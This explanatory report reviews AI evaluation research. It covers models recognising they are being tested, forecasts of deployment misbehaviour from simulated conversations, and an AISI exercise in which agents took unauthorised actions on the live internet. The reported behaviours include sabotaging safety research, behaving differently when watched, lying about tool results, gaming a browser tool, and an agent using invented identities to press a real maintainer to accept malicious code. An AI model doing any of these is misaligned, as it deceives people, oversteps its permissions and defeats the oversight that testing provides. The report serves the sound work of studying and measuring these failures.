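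The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tried to make its scenarios harder for models to recognise as tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. In some scenarios, the research would change or replace the model itself. The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some runs, but every flagged run that people checked was a false alarm.

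However, the models often suspected that they were being tested. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned this possibility in 12.7% of cases when it answered without reasoning first and in 17.1% when it reasoned first. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

To find out how models recognised the tests, the researchers compared the tests with records of AISI staff using a coding assistant. They simulated the same ordinary tasks, showed models one real and one simulated record at a time, and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from real use, so the remaining clues were probably in the tasks themselves. Souly and colleagues argue that tasks that look like tests to a model would not invalidate the results if deployment included the same tasks, because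 they would look like tests there too. The argument is reasonable, but it would fail if deployment offered extra clues that the situation was real, such as months of genuine project history.

The researchers add that a model might sabotage research only when confident that nobody would catch it. In later tests, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6. AISI still could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they were aware of being tested.

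### Why 24% against 39% is not proof

In the robot benchmark, Alt looked for signs in the models' written reasoning that they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

The type of task could produce the same gap even if suspicion didn't make the model safer. Alt ran each task in six settings. In four, the model gave a single answer, and in the other two it controlled the robot step by step. Across the models whose reasoning Alt could read, suspicion appeared in 19% of single-answer episodes but only 6% of step-by-step ones, where unsafe actions were much more common. Suppose a model has the following results, and suspicion has no effect on its behaviour.

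| Setting | Episodes | Share in which the model suspects a test | Unsafe share, with or without suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 440 | 30% | 20% |
| Step-by-step control | 220 | 10% | 70% |

Combining the two settings gives 154 episodes with suspicion, of which about 42 (27%) are unsafe, and 506 without, of which about 200 (40%) are unsafe. This is close to the gap that Alt reported, even though suspicion had no effect. Results from the eleven tasks could be misleading in the same way if the more obvious hazards made a model both more careful and more suspicious.

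A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a test, guessed that the testers wanted it to mix bleach with acid, and did so. Alt concludes that awareness of being tested does not appear to affect outcomes systematically.

Even if suspicion caused the whole difference, a model that suspected a test in a fifth of episodes would lower the measured unsafe rate only from 39% to 36%. The setting had a much larger effect. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 2% of episodes when Alt asked in a chat what a robot should do, and in 80% when the model controlled the simulated arm. In chat it was as safe as the two GPT models tested, which stayed at or below 10% in every setting. A developer who chose a robot controller by its chat results could have made a serious mistake, as could a buyer who chose between the two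 butyl seals on oven results alone.

The study used a simulated arm rather than a real robot in a kitchen, and its eleven tasks are too few for precise estimates. But the result does not depend on a model hiding anything. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the models had noted the hazard before acting.

### Experiments that change awareness directly

To learn whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to alter that suspicion while keeping the task the same. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) edited models' written reasoning to add or remove the idea that they were in a test. Covert misbehaviour became less common when the idea was added and more common when it was removed. This is much better evidence of cause than comparing episodes in which suspicion did or did not arise by itself.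 However, an inserted sentence about testing may also remind a model of its rules, so the edit may change more than its suspicion.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints, which label the kinds of data in a program, when it recognised a test but not in deployment. They then altered the model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of testing, using a pattern they had found in the model before that training. The altered model wrote code in tests much as it did in deployment.

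The researchers could check the method because they had created the habit and knew how the model behaved in deployment. Testers looking for an unknown fault don't have that knowledge. If they suppress the model's awareness of being tested and it still behaves well, either the model is safe or the method failed to suppress whatever the model uses to recognise a test.

### Simulating a release before it happens

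Testers can avoid some of these problems by using real conversations. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 study at OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with one model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. An automated grader then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After the new model's release, they applied the same grader to its real conversations and compared the rates.

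The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. In its main trial, the researchers used conversations with GPT-5.2 to make predictions about GPT-5.4. They improved their method after GPT-5.4's release but fixed the final predictions before looking at the results, so the forecasts were blind but not strictly made before release.

The simulated conversations were much less recognisable as tests than traditional tests were. GPT-5.2, acting as a detector, classified at least 98.9% of records in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In tests for scheming and cheating, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people were overseeing it in 62% to 76% of samples, but it did so in only 0.12% of real conversations. On every measure of awareness, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of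 the rate in real ones.

### Predicted and observed rates

The table gives eight of the 20 categories. Rates are per 100,000 replies, and the error is the larger of the predicted and observed rates divided by the smaller.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
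| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web.

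The forecast for lying about tools was the most impressive, because the rate had more than tripled since GPT-5.2 and the simulation predicted almost all of the increase. Across all 20 categories, 15 predictions were within a factor of two, which is good by the standards of hardware life prediction. But all nine errors larger than a factor of 1.5 were underestimates, so someone using these forecasts to decide whether to release GPT-5.4 would have expected less bad behaviour than users encountered.

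The simulation also did no better overall than a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Its advantage was in categories where behaviour changed most. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. After a small update, a developer may therefore learn as much from old records as from a simulation, but cannot use those records to predict a large change.

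Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, such as how web tools responded. They found this by having GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own release, so that the users' messages came from the right period. If the simulation had matched the real system perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. OpenAI has since fixed the part of the process that the researchers mainly suspect.

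Another possible remedy would be to scale each forecast by the ratio of observed to simulated rates for the previous model. For GPT-5.2, the simulation gave a harassment rate of 37.6, and the observed rate was 56.0. Multiplying GPT-5.4's forecast by the same ratio raises it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the observed 63.4. But for help with non-violent wrongdoing, the same correction would change a good forecast of 12.0 to 8.0, when the observed rate was 11.4. The correction clearly improves the forecast in only four of the nine content categories with both sets of figures. The ratio varied too much between models to be a reliable conversion factor.

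### A power law for difficult prompts

The same study tried to convert results from a harsher test. OpenAI keeps a set of challenging prompts, drawn from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. For each of nine kinds of disallowed content, the researchers plotted the failure rate on these prompts against the rate in deployment for three earlier models, and fitted

log q = α log x + β,

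where x is the failure rate on the challenging prompts, q is the rate in deployment, and α and β are constants. This is a power law, like the one engineers use for voltage, with only three points to fit it.

The power law performed poorly where the relation between failure rates in testing and deployment changed. On challenging prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, the failure rate fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4. The fitted line therefore predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies in deployment, but the observed rate was 11.4, hardly lower than before. Developers may have fixed the weaknesses that the prompts tested but not those that ordinary users encountered. For extremism, all the models passed every challenging prompt, while the failure rate in deployment rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 to 4.6 for GPT-5.4.

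Simulated deployment was more accurate than the power law in six of the nine categories, but the researchers do not treat this comparison as confirmed because they corrected an error in the power-law forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The result for the direction of change was clearer. Over three successive releases, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulated deployment predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these and the challenging prompts in seven, which is about what chance would give.

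### Rare and new behaviours

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations, like any random test, would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. They searched GPT-5.4's real conversations for unknown kinds of bad behaviour and found none, but they could expect to detect only those that occurred at least once in about 35,000 replies.

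Old conversations also can't show how people will use a new feature. If a model gains the ability to buy things, few earlier users will have asked it to. The simulation covered only the model's next reply, so it could not show how users would change their requests in response to the new model. The researchers also left out conversations with attached files and all business, programming and developer traffic.

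The study had one encouraging result for new behaviours. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a search of simulated conversations would have found it before release. But the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search. Their forecast for the same behaviour in GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21.

Agents that carry out long tasks are harder to simulate, because their results depend on files and websites that may have changed. OpenAI used another model to imitate the responses of software tools in about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. When that model had the original files and records of similar tool use, a detector chose the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the files and records, the figure was 11.6%. The researchers published predictions for GPT-5.5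 in this setting, but no comparison with its later behaviour.

Both the predicted and the observed rates came from the same automated grader, so both would miss any misbehaviour the grader cannot detect. Close agreement between them shows that the simulated and real conversations were similar, but not that either count is complete.

Outside researchers have less data, but they could use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, without the company's permission. Using WildChat increased the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the predictions were still accurate enough to give a rough idea of common behaviours.

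### A test that affected real people

In July 2026, AI agents in a test at AISI carried out the behaviour the test was simulating, but against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

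*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the number for Anthropic's own model as nine of 43 runs, or 21%. This does not estimate the failure rate for customers, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that block dangerous uses. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. The runs were not independent either, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

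These conditions do not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The incident weakens the claim that models deceive people only in contrived stories, although it does not show how often they would do so in normal use. AISI knew that the failure could occur outside the laboratory, whereas the engineer who redesigned the television transformer had to guess.

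The agents may have believed that the people were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by replaying the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

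*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) also reports that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. This is evidence against the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought no real person was involved. The result isn't conclusive, because a model may not believe what it reads in a prompt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

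Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the drop in attacks. The replays alone can't settle this. Someone would have to reduce the newer models' awareness and run the replays again.

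Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for similar events and found no others as serious. This search does not provide a failure rate for models that can reach real systems, because the records came mainly from tests and training, and in most of them a model probably had no route to a real system.

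### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in pre-release tests and how they behave in the real world. They say the gap arises because many tests do not measure the ability they are supposed to measure, good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and testers cannot anticipate every way people will use a model.

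In one example, which involved no deception or awareness of being tested, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed. In another study, models with strong test results gave unsafe or ambiguous medical answers in some of more than 300,000 real interactions. Hiding the tests better from the models would not have exposed these errors, because the tests did not include the conditions in which they appeared.

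Experiments provide better evidence of why such gaps arise, because researchers can repeat a scenario, change one feature and see what happens. They have found that some models become far less safe when controlling a robot, and that awareness of being tested can suppress misbehaviour. These findings are fairly reliable for the models and tasks tested, but they provide little evidence of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment, because the researchers chose the situations. The blackmail study, the robot benchmark and AISI's sabotage tests did not observe models in deployment.

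Deployment evidence can supply the missing frequencies, but there is much less of it. Only Williams and colleagues compared numerical forecasts with what happened after release. Their results support using simulated deployment to forecast common misbehaviour in chat, where most forecasts were within a factor of two. But the results come from one company's study of its own closely related models, and outsiders can't check them against the conversations, which are private.

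Neither kind of evidence is yet strong for rare and severe failures, and collecting more conversations would not be enough on its own. To check a forecast of one failure in 10 million conversations, observing ten failures would take about 100 million conversations, more than 140 times the number from GPT-5.4's release. An automated grader that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless conversations would also produce about 1,000 false alarms, and people would have to separate the ten real failures from them.
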